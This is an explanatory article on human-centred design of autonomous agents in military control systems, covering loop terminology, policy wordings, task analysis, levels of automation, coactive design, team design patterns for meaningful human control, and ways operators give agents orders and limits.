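# Human-centred design of autonomous agents in integrated control systems

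## Control systems, their operators and the agents added to them

Human-centred design of autonomous agents is a branch of human factors engineering, the study of how people work with machines. The agents are software that interprets sensor data, proposes plans and sometimes carries them out alongside the people in a control room. Designers try to fit this software to the work of the people responsible for the result, and to make sure those people can understand, correct and stop the software. Many of the methods come from aviation. Most of the cases are military, because warships, air battle management centres and drone control stations depend on *integrated control systems*, which join sensors, decision tools, platform controls and sometimes weapons so that operators can run them together.

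### A warship's operations room

The operations room of a frigate or destroyer is a windowless compartment full of consoles connected to the ship's combat management system. The system receives data from the ship's radar and sonar, receivers that detect other vessels' radar emissions, aircraft transponder replies, and reports that friendly ships send over a data link. It merges these data into tracks, each shown on a screen as a symbol with a number, position, course and speed. The crew can also operate the missiles, guns and decoys from these consoles.

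During a watch, some operators compile a picture of what is around the ship. One tracks contacts in the air, another those on the surface and another those underwater, and each tries to identify every contact they track. Supervisors check their work. A warfare officer decides which contacts need a closer look and directs the ship in combat on the captain's behalf. Most of a watch is spent on airliners, fishing boats and false echoes. If an aircraft turns towards the ship and does not answer the radio, the same people have a few minutes to identify it, warn it, manoeuvre and ask the captain whether to fire.

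A control room can fail even when its equipment works. On 3 July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's recordings show the aircraft climbing, but operators told their captain that it was descending. The US Navy's investigators concluded that the combat system had performed as designed and that stress had led the crew to misread it. They also noted that the large screens did not display altitude, so the design was as much at fault as the crew's stress.

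### What the software does without being told

Three sorts of software may sit in that room, and they differ in how much they do without instruction.

*Fixed automation* follows rules that engineers wrote in advance. An example is the Phalanx gun, a ship's last-ditch defence against missiles. Once the crew switch it to automatic, it tracks and fires at whatever meets its criteria for speed and heading. The rules may be elaborate, but the gun does only what they cover.

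Instead of such a rulebook, a *learning-based decision aid* uses a model that its developers have trained on past examples. When a new track appears, the model returns a label, perhaps "airliner, 93%". It can be wrong in ways that nobody listed beforehand, but it only labels the track it is given and does not collect more data or act on the result.

An *agent* built on a language model starts from a goal, such as an officer's request to find which contacts could threaten a tanker by dawn and how to cover it. The agent chooses which databases to query and which tools to run, and uses each result to choose the next step. It may also pass part of the job to another agent or keep notes for the next watch. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes agency as a matter of degree: a system has agency to the extent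 that it pursues goals without explicit procedures, acts on its surroundings without a person in between, and adapts to unforeseen events. The paper also separates the model from the agent (the model plus its memory, tools and control loop), and both from the deployed system, which includes other agents, the operators and their organisation. Testing the model alone therefore misses much of what happens in an operations room. The paper reports that in June 2026 the US Department of War (the renamed Department of Defense) launched Agent Network, whose agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options.

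An agent's freedom to choose its steps is separate from its authority to act. The Phalanx can fire despite having almost no discretion, while a planning agent with a great deal of discretion may be unable to launch anything. Engineers grade authority on scales called levels of automation, and a designer can set it separately for each task. The word "agent" predates language models, and in many older experiments on human–agent teams it meant a script with a few canned responses, so findings from those experiments do not necessarily apply to agents built on language models.

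### In, on and out of the loop

A person's authority over such software is usually described in terms of a loop. With a *human in the loop*, the system waits for someone's approval before it acts, for example before launching a missile. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts unless someone stops it. With the *human out of the loop*, it selects and acts with nobody in a position to intervene. The Pentagon's categories of semi-autonomous, operator-supervised autonomous and autonomous weapons follow roughly the same division, though Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

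*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) traces a confusion about the phrase "in the loop" back through the engineering literature. In a control loop, readings flow from sensors to a controller and commands flow back to the machinery, so a person in that loop changes what happens. In everyday use, being "in the loop" only means being kept informed. An operator can be informed without having any control, for example by watching every step on a screen with no way to halt the process. An operator can also have the power to approve an action without having followed the reasoning behind it, and a record of the event would still list that person as in the loop.

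Wilson and colleagues modelled the charge in their title on "greenwashing" because they argue that the phrase "in the loop" now serves mainly to reassure. One typical definition asks only for human input "at some level", which almost any system can meet. European data protection rules also give people certain rights only where a decision rests solely on automated processing, so a firm has a reason to put a person somewhere in the process and say no more about it. Wilson and colleagues propose asking what effect the person has on the decision, and what evidence there is of it. They mostly criticise civil decision systems, and they accept that the metaphor fits machinery with real feedback. A warship has systems of both kinds. Its gun and missile control are loops in the engineer's sense, but an agent that drafts a plan from a dozen databases is not part of such a loop, and describing the officer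 who signs the plan as "in the loop" gives a reader very little information.

Advocates of military autonomy also dislike the phrase, but for a different reason. An article in War on the Rocks objects that it suggests continuous oversight at the tactical level, which even conventional weapons do not have, since nobody supervises a shell in flight. Both groups consider the phrase misleading, but they disagree about the remedy. Wilson and colleagues want proof that the person makes a difference during the decision, while the article places most of the human contribution before the weapon is released, in the judgment of the person who authorises force. For agents that re-plan as they go, the demand for proof seems harder to drop, because the person who authorised the task may not have foreseen the steps.

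### The official wordings

Official texts mostly avoid the term "human in the loop", but they differ in what they use instead. *Meaningful human control*, as philosophers define it, requires that a system respond to relevant human reasons (tracking) and that a person who understands it can be held responsible for what it does (tracing). The US Department of Defense instead asks for designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that this means people decide how, when, where and why to employ a weapon, which may then operate by itself without manual control or a human in the loop. The department's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* also requires interface designers to ensure that trained operators can readily understand the controls, see the system's status and follow clear procedures for switching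 functions on and off. But it covers only weapon systems, so it does not apply to a planning agent that is not part of one. According to *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), the UN's group of governmental experts used to speak of meaningful human control and now prefers "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The paper itself proposes replacing control with command. The UN phrase includes the word "control", which the American one omits, and makes the amount of control required depend on the context. Officers in a coalition may have to work under several of these formulations at once. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, counts three among Australia's partners.

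Neither the American directive nor the UN talks were settled by late 2026. On 5 June President Trump ordered the directive updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The deadline fell in early September. The American wording above comes from the January 2023 edition, and a later edition may change it. Senator Ruben Gallego asked what the Pentagon was doing to prevent so fast a rewrite from causing unintended harm to Americans and allies, as DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports. A Senate defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that its drafters do not say what such judgment would involve.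 In Geneva, the expert group's March session ended in sharp disagreement over whether to make the UN phrase binding, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). On 21 November the UN weapons convention's member states failed to agree on treaty negotiations, which the United States and Russia opposed. They gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument and postponed deciding whether it will be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia would not accept even the word "negotiate", so the mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

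### Human-centred design as a process

*Human-centred design* is a way to find out what to build, which none of these wordings specifies. The international standard for it, ISO 9241-210, describes a cycle of four activities. The design team studies who will use the system, for what tasks and in what conditions. It writes down what those users need. It produces a design, which may be only a paper sketch at first, and then evaluates the design against the needs, normally with users. If the design fails, the team returns to whichever activity caused the failure.

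Suppose that in a simulator trial the warfare officers ignore an agent's plans. The team may find that the plans are good but arrive while the officers are talking on the radio. The team then has to go back to the study of the officers' work, which was incomplete, rather than improve the plans.

Manufacturers can call any product "human-centred", so the term deserves the same suspicion as "in the loop". The standard at least makes the claim checkable, because one can ask which operators the team observed, what those operators needed, and what changed in the design after they tried it. A team that can't name any such change is probably using the term only as a label. Following the design cycle does not prove that the product is good, since even a careful team can build something that operators misuse.

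### Teammate or tool

Researchers in this field have long argued over whether to call an agent a teammate, and the argument is partly about design. Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues set out the case for the team view in a 2004 article on ten challenges for making automation a "team player". People who work together need to predict one another, redirect one another and notice when they no longer understand the situation in the same way. Software that takes part in joint work needs similar abilities, and it also needs to signal when it is about to change its plan. A designer who thinks of it only as a tool may leave these abilities out. Hepworth and colleagues likewise see machines in military command moving from tools towards teammates as their abilities grow and their users become familiar with them.

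Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist and the best-known opponent of the metaphor of the machine as a teammate, argues in the 2022 book *Human-Centered AI* that it leads designers to imitate people when they should exploit what computers do differently. The metaphor also blurs responsibility, since a program cannot share the blame for a bad decision as a human teammate can. Military doctrine gives this objection some support. The Australian doctrine that Hepworth and colleagues quote gives a commander responsibility, authority and accountability, and describes trust between commander and subordinate as mutual. Hepworth and colleagues consider whether a machine can meet the principles by which commanders delegate to subordinates, and for a number of these principles they answer "Yes and No".

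Much of the disagreement over the word "team" goes away once it is clear what the word is used to justify. People who prefer "tool" have little reason to object if it justifies requiring agents to be predictable, easy to redirect and able to report changes of plan. Shneiderman wants controllable systems too. Their objection stands if the word is used to justify an operator deferring to the agent as to a colleague, or an organisation spreading the blame. "Human–agent team" is safest when it means only that people and agents have tasks that depend on each other, with responsibility left among the people.

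### Measuring awareness, workload and trust

Designers have to find out whether an agent helps the people who use it. Three properties of the operator come up in almost every study.

*Situation awareness* is an operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The psychologist Mica Endsley, who set out these three levels, also devised the standard test, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. The experimenter freezes a simulation at a moment the operator cannot predict, blanks the screens and asks questions, such as whether the track to the north is climbing or descending, which contacts are behaving like a threat, and which will come within range first. The score for each level is the share of answers that match the simulator's record. The Vincennes crew would have got the first question wrong. The method is objective, but it interrupts the work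 and tests memory as well as awareness. Operators who don't memorise a track's altitude because they know where to find it score lower than they should.

*Workload* is the mental demand that a task places on the operator. The usual instrument is NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, the operator rates six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and performance (where a high number means a poor one). The operator then goes through the 15 possible pairs of these and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the load. The number of times an item wins is its weight, so the weights add up to 15, and

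workload = (sum of each rating × its weight) ÷ 15.

An operator might rate mental demand at 80, time pressure at 70, performance at 40, effort at 60, frustration at 50 and physical demand at 10, with weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 in that order. The weighted score is 970 ÷ 15, or about 65. Many researchers skip the pairwise comparisons and take the plain average, which here is about 52, so scores from the two versions are not interchangeable. In both versions the operator rates the whole session at once, so the score can fail to reflect two frantic minutes in a quiet hour.

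*Calibrated trust* is trust that matches how reliable the agent is in the situation at hand. Questionnaires can measure trust, but a more direct check compares how often the operator follows the agent with how often the agent is right. The comparison has to be made case by case. Suppose an aid labels 100 tracks as hostile or not hostile and gets 80 right. Two operators each accept 80 of its labels and reverse the other 20, so both appear perfectly calibrated. The first accepts 64 correct labels and 16 wrong ones, as expected if the operator picked at random, and makes 68 correct decisions, fewer than the aid alone. The second accepts 78 correct labels and 2 wrong ones and makes 96 correct decisions. Researchers therefore report two error rates, one for following wrong advice and one for rejecting right advice.

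Reliance is behaviour, and trust is only one of its causes. A tired operator, for example, may accept everything because checking takes too long. Richard and colleagues point out that operators can calibrate their reliance only against a defined baseline of performance. Testers can establish this baseline fairly easily for a fixed rule, but for an agent that chooses its own sources and steps, they must first decide which tasks and conditions the baseline should cover. An agent that keeps memories between runs may also perform differently a month after the trial.

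## Studying the operator's work and dividing it with agents

Designers can measure operators' awareness, workload and trust only once operators have something to try. Before that, designers have to decide what the agent should do, which requires knowing how operators do the work without it. Manuals are a poor guide to this because experienced operators depart from the written procedure when it doesn't fit the situation.

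### Finding out what operators do

Most teams start with *task analysis*. In its hierarchical form, the analyst takes a goal such as identifying an aircraft, breaks it into successively smaller subtasks, and notes what makes the operator move from one to the next. This captures the steps but little of the thinking. *Cognitive task analysis* adds the knowledge and reasoning that each step takes, and *goal-directed task analysis* adds the information an operator needs to stay aware of the situation. For example, the US National Academies' *Flight to the Future* (1997) related earlier researchers' detailed lists of air traffic controllers' tasks to the mental processes behind them, to find where a controller's performance is vulnerable.

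Interviews about *critical incidents* bring out things that experts do without noticing. The interviewer asks for a real event in which the person's skill mattered, such as a night when a warfare officer nearly misidentified a contact. The officer first tells the story without interruption. The two then build a timeline, mark the points where the officer could have acted differently, and discuss what the officer saw or heard at each point, what it seemed to mean, and what a beginner would have missed. When Gary Klein and colleagues interviewed fire commanders this way in the 1980s, the commanders said they had seldom compared options. They said they had recognised the kind of fire they were facing and taken the first course that seemed workable. An agent that presents three ranked plans may not suit people who decide this way. These interviews rely on memory, though, and people make their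 decisions sound more orderly once they know the outcome.

In a simulated scenario, the analyst can watch operators make decisions and can stage events that are too rare or dangerous to wait for in real operations. Operators can also work with an agent that hasn't been built yet if a hidden person plays its part, a method known as the Wizard of Oz technique.

*The machine as a partner* describes PRODEC, a method that combines expert interviews with repeated simulation. Its developers used it in a project called MOHICAN to design a virtual assistant for French fighter pilots. The name combines "procedural", for the pilots' accounts of how a mission unfolds, and "declarative", for a description of the functions and resources that the people and machines need. The method depends on distinguishing a *task*, which is what someone has prescribed, from an *activity*, which is what people actually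 do.

The MOHICAN team first turned pilots' stories into mission timelines and divided these into eleven processes. Three, such as piloting, run throughout a flight, and eight, such as avoiding a threat from the ground, start when needed. The team derived 21 functions from these processes. For each function, it recorded the role, the conditions under which it applies and the resources it uses, then proposed a split between pilot and assistant. It built the assistant into an existing combat flight simulator, with hidden people standing in for some of the parts that relied on speech recognition. Three fighter pilots flew missions of about an hour in five increasingly difficult rounds. The team recorded their eye movements, heart rates and actions, compared the activity with the task analysis, and revised the analysis and the assistant before the pilots flew again.

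The first round showed that pilots needed a reminder of the safe altitude and heading, a function nobody had listed. The team added it to the next version. Pilots trusted the assistant with this function in easy missions, but their trust fell sharply when a mission became demanding, which is presumably when a reminder is most useful. The last version included a running estimate of the pilot's workload, which agreed closely with heart rate readings.

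A human-centred design cycle should produce changes like the reminder, which interviews alone had missed. MOHICAN had three pilots and no other assistant for comparison, so it can't show that PRODEC leads to better assistants than other methods do. The paper calls the study "essentially methodological".

### From Fitts's list to levels of automation

Once a team knows the functions, it has to divide them between people and machines, which engineers call *function allocation*. The classic guide is a list of eleven statements in a 1951 report on air traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints the original. According to the list, people are better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long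 periods and recalling what is relevant, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. Machines are better at responding quickly with smooth and precise force, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively, and doing many things at once. Taken literally, the list assigns each function to whichever does it better.

Few people would now expect human memory to outperform a database. Fitts's group expected the list to become outdated. They compared people with "present-day machines" and warned that they could not foresee what engineers would build.

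The list treats each function as wholly human or wholly mechanical. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely operated undersea vehicles at MIT, proposed a ten-level scale running from one extreme to the other. In the wording that became standard, the computer gives no help at level 1. It offers all the options at level 2, a few at level 3 and a single recommendation at level 4. At level 5 it acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes within a set time. At level 7 it acts and then reports, at level 8 it reports only if asked, and at level 9 it reports only if it decides to. At level 10 it ignores the person. Level 5 corresponds to having a human in the loop, and level 6 to having a human on the loop.

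A single level of automation is too coarse a description for most systems, because a machine may do much of one part of a job and none of another. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split the job into four stages, each with its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A ship's identification aid could collect radar and transponder data on its own, suggest one label for the track, offer a few possible responses, and have no access to the radio or the weapons. To choose the levels, a designer first considers how each would affect the operator's workload, awareness, vigilance and skill, and then how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of an error would be.

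These criteria partly reflect the main objection to function allocation, which is that moving a function to a machine changes the work that remains. An operator who used to plot tracks by hand and now watches software do it has to check the software, notice when it is wrong and take over with less recent practice. Parasuraman and colleagues wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". In 2002, Sidney Dekker and David Woods went further, calling it a "substitution myth" that a machine can replace a person at a task without changing the rest of the work. They advised developers to ask how people and automation will coordinate instead of "who does what".

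In reply to critics of the Fitts list, de Winter and Dodou point out that the elaborate alternatives mostly cover narrow applications, and that researchers have tested many of them only in laboratories. They consider the list a good scientific theory because it captures the main regularity, which is that people automate what machines do better. But they also say that such a theory should explain allocation decisions people have already made, not guide engineering decisions. They therefore concede most of the critics' case as it applies to designing new agents.

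The defence of levels is more useful to a designer. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) answers David Kaber, who doubted that levels help with design, by combining stage and level into a "degree of automation". A higher degree improves routine performance but reduces the awareness that the operator will need if the automation fails. Engineers can also write levels into a contract. "The agent may draft a radio warning but may transmit it only after an operator approves" is a level-5 requirement for a single action, and a tester can check it in an afternoon. However, it doesn't specify what the operator would need to see in order to approve the warning sensibly or correct a bad draft. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than anyone expected.

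### Coactive design

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) presents a method that starts from *interdependence*, which the levels leave out. Interdependence means the relationships that people and machines rely on when they do a job together. Some of these are required, as when a robot cannot lift a load alone. Others are optional but helpful, such as a warning, a progress report or a remark that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues suspect that how teams handle these optional relationships separates great teams from good ones. A plain division of tasks does not account for such relationships.

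The analyst begins with an ordinary task analysis and lists the knowledge, skills and sensing that each subtask requires. The analyst then lists who could perform each subtask and who could assist, and assigns a colour to each possibility. The colours mean different things for performers and assistants.

For the performer, green means being able to do the subtask alone, yellow means being able to do it but not fully reliably, orange means being able to do only part of it, and red means being unable to do it. For the assistant, green means that help would make the work more efficient, yellow means that help would make the work more reliable, orange means that the performer cannot do the subtask without help, and red means that the assistant cannot help.

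The analyst derives three kinds of requirement from the arrangements worth supporting. Work is *observable* if each party can see the relevant parts of the other's status and knowledge of the task. It is *predictable* if each can rely on the other's actions when planning its own. It is *directable* if each can influence what the other does through orders, suggestions or timely information. The aim is to provide enough of each without giving the operator too much to look at.

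Suppose a design team is considering an agent that can read civil flight plans and a frigate's tracks. For an unidentified aircraft approaching the ship, a first table might look like this.

| Subtask | Agent performs / operator assists | Operator performs / agent assists | What the design must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect height, speed, transponder code and any matching flight plan | Green / red | Yellow / yellow | The operator sees each value, its trend and its age |
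| Judge whether the aircraft is behaving like an airliner | Yellow / yellow | Yellow / yellow | The operator sees the evidence behind the agent's label, knows when the agent will ask for help, and can reject a wrong flight plan |
| Warn the aircraft by radio and interpret the reply | Orange / orange | Green / green | The agent drafts the warning, and the operator's note of the reply reaches the agent |
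| Declare the aircraft hostile or not | Red (orders reserve this for a person) / red | Yellow / yellow | The agent shows any contrary evidence before the declaration, and the operator can reverse it on every console |

In the second row neither party is fully reliable and each can catch some of the other's errors, so the team would do well to support both arrangements. To do so, the agent must meet all three requirements. It must be observable, because the operator can't catch a bad label without seeing the height trend and the flight plan behind it. It must be predictable, with a fixed rule for when it asks for help, such as whenever the aircraft is more than ten minutes off its planned route. Otherwise the operator has to watch it constantly. It must also be directable, so that an operator who spots an error can discard the flight plan and have the agent judge again. The third row also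 requires people to keep the agent informed. The pilot replies by voice, and the agent will go on labelling the aircraft without that reply unless someone passes it on.

The colours are the designers' estimates, and wrongly marking a cell green is the most harmful mistake. If the agent sometimes attaches one aircraft's flight plan to another's track, the first cell should be yellow, and the operator needs a way to check the match.

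The team next chooses the mechanisms, which Johnson and colleagues admit is more of an art than a science. After adding each one, the team rechecks the table, because the new mechanism may disturb a relationship elsewhere. Suppose the team later improves the agent so that it can handle the radio call alone. The third row turns green, but the operator no longer hears the pilot's voice and so loses some of the evidence for the judgment in the second row and the declaration in the fourth. This is the substitution problem again, but here a design team can look for it.

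The best evidence for the method comes from a 2013 competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which 26 teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. Johnson's team used coactive design and won with 52 of a possible 60 points, while the runner-up scored 39. In one task, the robot had to pick up a hose and attach it to a tap. The team first tried to automate the grasp by recording a successful attempt and playing it back. This kept failing because neither the robot nor the operator could check the grip during playback. The team then let the operator preview each movement and change, repeat or skip it. The operator used 50 such recordings in the five competition runs of this task. Only half ran without intervention and eight failed, but the team recovered each time.

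In the same runs, the operator gave 99% of arm commands by dragging a virtual arm on the screen. For the other 1%, the operator needed the old joint-by-joint controls, and without them the team would have failed three of the five runs. Removing controls because people rarely use them is therefore risky.

The competition did not isolate the effect of the method, because the teams also differed in their walking software and their operators. The people who reported the win had also invented the method. The account of the hose task is stronger evidence than the ranking because it traces particular failures to a missing relationship and describes the repair.

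Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function*, turn the colours into numbers, scoring green as 3, yellow as 2, orange as 1 and red as 0, and add up each team member's scores. They want allocation to change during a mission, so that a job might go to the next best member if the most capable one has lost the others' trust. Their example is a simulated maze with four software agents and no people. It also shows the weakness of adding up scores, because a designer who looks only at totals can't tell which agent to send for tokens. The agent that collects tokens and a "neutral" agent both total 9 as performers, though the neutral agent can't collect tokens at all.

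### Drawing a team

A coactive table for a real operations room would fill many pages, and much of it would recur from one system to the next. *Team design patterns* are meant to make the recurring parts reusable. *Developing effective and resilient human agent teamwork* (2019) proposed a library of patterns that designers would choose from while building a system and that agents would use during operations to adapt when problems arise in teamwork. Schraagen, a psychologist at the Dutch research organisation TNO, and co-authors have applied patterns to observability, predictability and directability, the three requirements of coactive design.

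The notation looks like a comic strip. In the version that van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) use in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, each frame is a phase of the work, round figures are people and rectangular figures are agents. A solid arrow between frames means the next phase follows at once, and a dashed arrow means a delay of days or longer. Inside a frame, a figure holds up a block for each task it performs, and two figures under one block are doing the task jointly. A dashed arrow from one figure to another means the first is observing the second. Blocks are red if the task involves moral values and blue otherwise. People always have a heart, which stands for a model of moral values. An agent has no heart, half a heart if it can recognise a moral decision, or a whole heart if it is also meant to be able to resolve one.

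The example of the unidentified aircraft would take two frames. In the first, the agent holds up a blue block for collecting the data, the agent and the operator together hold up another for judging the aircraft's behaviour, and a dashed arrow runs from the operator to the agent. A solid arrow leads to the second frame, where the operator alone holds up a red block for declaring whether the aircraft is hostile.

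Each drawing comes with a list of requirements, advantages and disadvantages. van der Waa and colleagues wrote three patterns this way and later tested them with health professionals in a simulated triage task. In *data-driven decision support*, the agent only advises. It needs no moral competence, but it doesn't reduce anyone's workload, and its advice may influence people without their noticing. In *dynamic task allocation*, the agent passes moral decisions to the person and handles the rest. Partial moral competence is enough, provided that the agent recognises those decisions accurately. If it misses one and also explains itself badly, it will make a choice it wasn't designed to make, and the person may not find out. In *supervised autonomy*, the agent makes every decision using a model of values that people give it and correct between missions. This is fast, but the supervisors can't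 follow every decision.

Such drawings are valuable because they let an engineer and an officer argue about the same thing, but they don't show pace within a phase. The frames would look identical whether an operator had ten seconds or ten minutes to review the agent's work, so someone has to write the time available into the requirements.

### Five patterns for meaningful human control

van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025), in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, use patterns to answer a question that the official wordings leave open, namely what a person must be able to know and do for control to count as meaningful. Their five patterns differ in when the person exercises control, how many people share it, and whether they specify actions or goals.

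In *real-time control*, one operator directs a machine, or supervises it and intervenes, and the machine responds immediately. A soldier flying a small reconnaissance drone is a clear example. The operator needs situation awareness, which here includes moral concerns, such as whose privacy the camera is invading. Real-time control suits unpredictable settings because the operator can react to unexpected events. It fails when the link drops, when events happen too fast for a person to react, or when the operator has too much to follow.

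*Distributed real-time control* spreads that load over several people. A Reaper drone has a pilot and a sensor operator side by side at a ground station, often supported by a mission coordinator and an intelligence analyst elsewhere. None of them needs all the information as long as the group has it. The pattern depends on communication, and it fails when, for example, the analyst knows there are civilians near the target but the pilot does not. Dividing the work this way also makes it harder to assign responsibility.

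Sometimes nobody can control a machine as it acts, because it is under water, its signal is jammed, it must keep radio silence, it acts too fast, or there are too many machines. With *prior control*, people give precise instructions beforehand and the machine carries them out. The Harpy, an Israeli munition, circles for up to two hours in search of a radar with a specified signature, then attacks it without further instructions. Instead of situation awareness, the operator needs what van Diggelen and colleagues call *anticipatory awareness*, the ability to imagine the morally important situations that the machine may meet. In their example of failure, a drone photographs a village on a route planned to avoid sacred buildings, but a funeral procession is crossing the route. The operator has no control over what happens, because nobody thought of funerals. Prior control therefore suits predictable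 surroundings and short delays between instruction and action. The Harpy's two-hour limit serves partly to shorten the period that the operator must forecast.

The Phalanx, a ship's automatic gun, shows how the first and third patterns can overlap. The crew can switch it off, so they nominally control it in real time. But when a missile is seconds away, they are unlikely to switch the gun off in time. They made the meaningful decision earlier, when they switched it to automatic with whatever they knew then about nearby aircraft.

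*Goal-based control* also happens beforehand, but the person supplies only a goal and the machine works out the actions. This suits jobs whose details can't be known in advance or would take too long to spell out. It adds a second requirement, *system understanding*, which means that the operator must be able to predict how the machine will pursue the goal in the conditions it meets. The operator doesn't need expertise in neural networks. For a driver using satellite navigation, it is enough to know that the route will follow roads and obey basic traffic rules. Van Diggelen and colleagues contrast this with the fictional microdrones of the 2017 campaign film *Slaughterbots*, which hunt people from an uploaded photograph. An operator would have to know how the drones treat lookalikes, half-hidden faces and bystanders, and probably couldn't. Van Diggelen and colleagues rule out broader goals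 such as "win the battle" altogether.

This is the pattern that planning agents built on language models most resemble, since an officer sets the goal and leaves the steps to the agent. The consequences are milder while the agent can only propose. But the officer is likely to understand how the agent works less well than a driver understands a navigation system, because the agent may handle the same request differently next time.

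In the last pattern, *human–machine teaming*, people and machines work on the job together and make contact only when they need to, so human control is neither constant nor absent. In the example, two dog-like robots scout ahead during a house search, one finding a hidden compartment and the other a man in a closet, while two soldiers follow and make the arrest. The soldiers have to stay ready to step in throughout. They also need *justified team trust*, or good grounds to believe that the robots will do the right things, pursue the right goals and call on them when necessary. This trust grows slowly through work together. If people trust the robots more than the evidence supports, they stop checking, and the failure is hard to notice because nothing looks wrong. Van Diggelen and colleagues judged that this pattern was not yet feasible and that language models were still too limited for it.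 Models have improved a great deal since then, which weakens the second judgment more than the first, because even a more capable agent has to build up a record with its operators before their trust in it is justified.

Other patterns are possible besides these five. Three options on each of three dimensions give 27 combinations, and van Diggelen and colleagues picked the ones that matter most in current debates about weapons. A navigator who sets a ship's waypoints and changes them under way, for instance, is controlling goals in real time. As a rule of thumb, they recommend the simplest pattern that the job allows, and a more complex one only for a compelling reason. Speed, radio silence, poor links and large numbers of machines favour the later patterns, while unpredictability and high risk favour the first two.

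The two sets of pressures often occur together. Defending a ship against fast missiles in a strait full of airliners happens too fast for real-time control and is too unpredictable for prior control, and van Diggelen and colleagues considered the pattern that could in principle handle both out of reach. The remaining option is to narrow the task until a simpler pattern fits, as the Harpy's designers did with its time limit. A crew might allow automatic fire only within a narrow arc, below a certain height or for the next ten minutes, so that they have less to foresee.

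## Giving agents orders and limits, and taking control back

The chosen pattern determines who controls what, but the operator still exercises that control through orders. Less detailed orders are quicker to give but leave more for the agent to work out. Operators who direct several machines at once have little choice but to give such orders. Ernst et al., for example, expect planning and managing escort drones to become a fighter pilot's main job, while flying the aircraft becomes less important.

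### Four ways to give an order

Suppose a frigate is escorting a tanker, and the warfare officer wants a drone to look at a small boat heading towards it.

The officer could use *step-by-step commands*, such as "fly to this position", "hold at 300 metres" and "point the camera east". The drone receives numbers and has to infer almost nothing beyond how to get there. Its typical mistake is to follow an order exactly when the order no longer makes sense, such as flying to where the boat was two minutes ago. It will also go wrong if the officer means feet and the software expects metres. Step-by-step commands work for one drone, but they take up most of the officer's attention.

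A *play* is a procedure programmed into the software in advance. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman developed the idea and took the term from team sports, where a coach calls a move by name and the players know how to carry it out. The officer might call "inspect contact" and fill in the track number, a minimum distance and a return time. *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002) describes an early version for one or a few people directing several vehicles. The operator and the software use the same hierarchy of tasks, in which "inspect contact" might break down into approaching, circling, filming and returning. The officer can call the whole play or go down a level and specify one part, such as the direction of approach.

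The agent has to infer whatever the officer left blank, which is where misunderstandings arise. If the play's designers had merchant ships in mind, the standard circle may keep the drone too far out to see what is on a small boat's deck. The officer may also call a play that fits badly because nothing on the menu fits better, so it helps to keep the older commands available. *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) describes experiments in which people played capture-the-flag with up to eight simulated robots against an equal number of opponents, using plays, step-by-step waypoints or both. The flexible interface improved performance, but the robots ran fixed behaviours, so the experiments could not show how well an agent interprets an order.

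Stating *intent in ordinary language* leaves the most for the agent to interpret. If an operator says "Find out whether that boat is a threat, and don't scare it off", the agent has only that sentence and the ship's data from which to infer what would count as a threat, how close is too close and when it has seen enough. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, warned that an agent may misinterpret a command because its model of the world doesn't match the operator's. They still considered agents' ability to communicate with people primitive. Agents built on language models cope much better with loosely worded requests, but that makes their misreadings harder to notice, because a plan based on the wrong interpretation can look as competent as one based on the right one.

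Soldiers guard against this with a *back-brief*, in which the subordinate explains the order back to the commander. An agent can do the same, provided it does more than repeat the words. It could say, "I will stay three kilometres south of the boat, film it for ten minutes and report a threat if it turns towards the tanker at more than 20 knots", and the officer could correct any detail that was wrong. Another remedy is to restrict the language. Hepworth and colleagues point to JSwarm, a compact language for guiding swarms of machines, whose designers borrowed its structure from Jingulu, an Australian Aboriginal language.

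With any of these methods, the officer can also *set limits in advance*. The drone might have to stay two kilometres from the boat, keep out of a neighbouring state's airspace, return with a third of its fuel left and report any change in the boat's course. The agent has to judge whether it is about to cross a limit, and its last fix on the boat may be half a minute old. Two limits can conflict, for instance if the only route home that leaves enough fuel crosses the forbidden airspace. An agent can also mistake a reporting threshold for a prohibition, or the reverse.

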